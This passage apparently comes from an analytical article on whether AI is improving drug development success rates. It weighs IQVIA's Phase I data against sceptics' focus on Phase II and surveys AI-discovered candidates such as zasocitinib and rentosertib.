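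Roland doesn't say how many programmes were in the AI group. If, for example, 15 of 20 programmes had succeeded, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate would run from 53% to 89%. Matching companies by size doesn't ensure that their drugs treat similar diseases, and the AI group's preference for known targets may have raised its success rate. Companies may also stop advertising their use of AI on a drug after it fails, which would make that use harder for IQVIA to verify.

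Whatever its cause, the improvement hasn't reached the industry as a whole. Roland reports that overall success rates were unchanged from the year before, while development took longer, partly because of slow enrolment and longer gaps between trials. He sees evidence of AI's effect on success rates at small companies, but not on overall speed or efficiency. IQVIA sells AI services, so it had little reason to play down a gain in speed.

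Sceptics reply that Phase I is the wrong phase to judge by. It mainly tests whether a drug is safe, while Phase II is usually the first real test of whether it works. Rachel DeVay Jacobson, chief scientific officer of Powerhouse Biology, told Scientific Computing World that AI has improved speed and safety but hasn't produced more effective drugs. She added that there are too few cases for statistical analysis. Her description fits IQVIA's results well, since a safer drug that is no more effective should do better in Phase I and about the same in Phase II.

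David Shaywitz co-wrote a review that modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage of drug development. Improving clinical success, especially around Phase II, made the most difference. Yet much of the work on AI goes into finding molecules that act on a target, where data are plentiful. In Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), Shaywitz compares this to searching for lost keys under a streetlight. He also points out that earlier advances such as genomics didn't noticeably raise the industry's productivity, so impressive technology alone is weak evidence that AI will.

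Phase II matters because most candidates fail there, just before the most expensive trials. A speaker quoted by Yicai said only 28.9% of drugs move on from Phase II, and a Phase III trial costs between $19 million and $127 million. His company is building a tool to help decide which drugs should move on, but his figures match the usual view of the industry.

*The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares Phase II to a slow toll booth, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota. If AI only supplies more candidates of the same quality, companies will have more candidates waiting for trials and higher trial costs. This would look like progress if companies measured candidates per year, and it might also look like progress if they measured cost per candidate.

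No drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, which the FDA should decide on in early 2027. Even its approval wouldn't settle much, because people disagree about whether it counts as a drug discovered with AI. Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

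Insilico's rentosertib, a treatment for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, fits the label better. Yicai describes it as the first drug developed entirely with the help of generative AI to reach Phase III, and the trial recently enrolled its first patient. Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, said the company was "a bit nervous" about the result.
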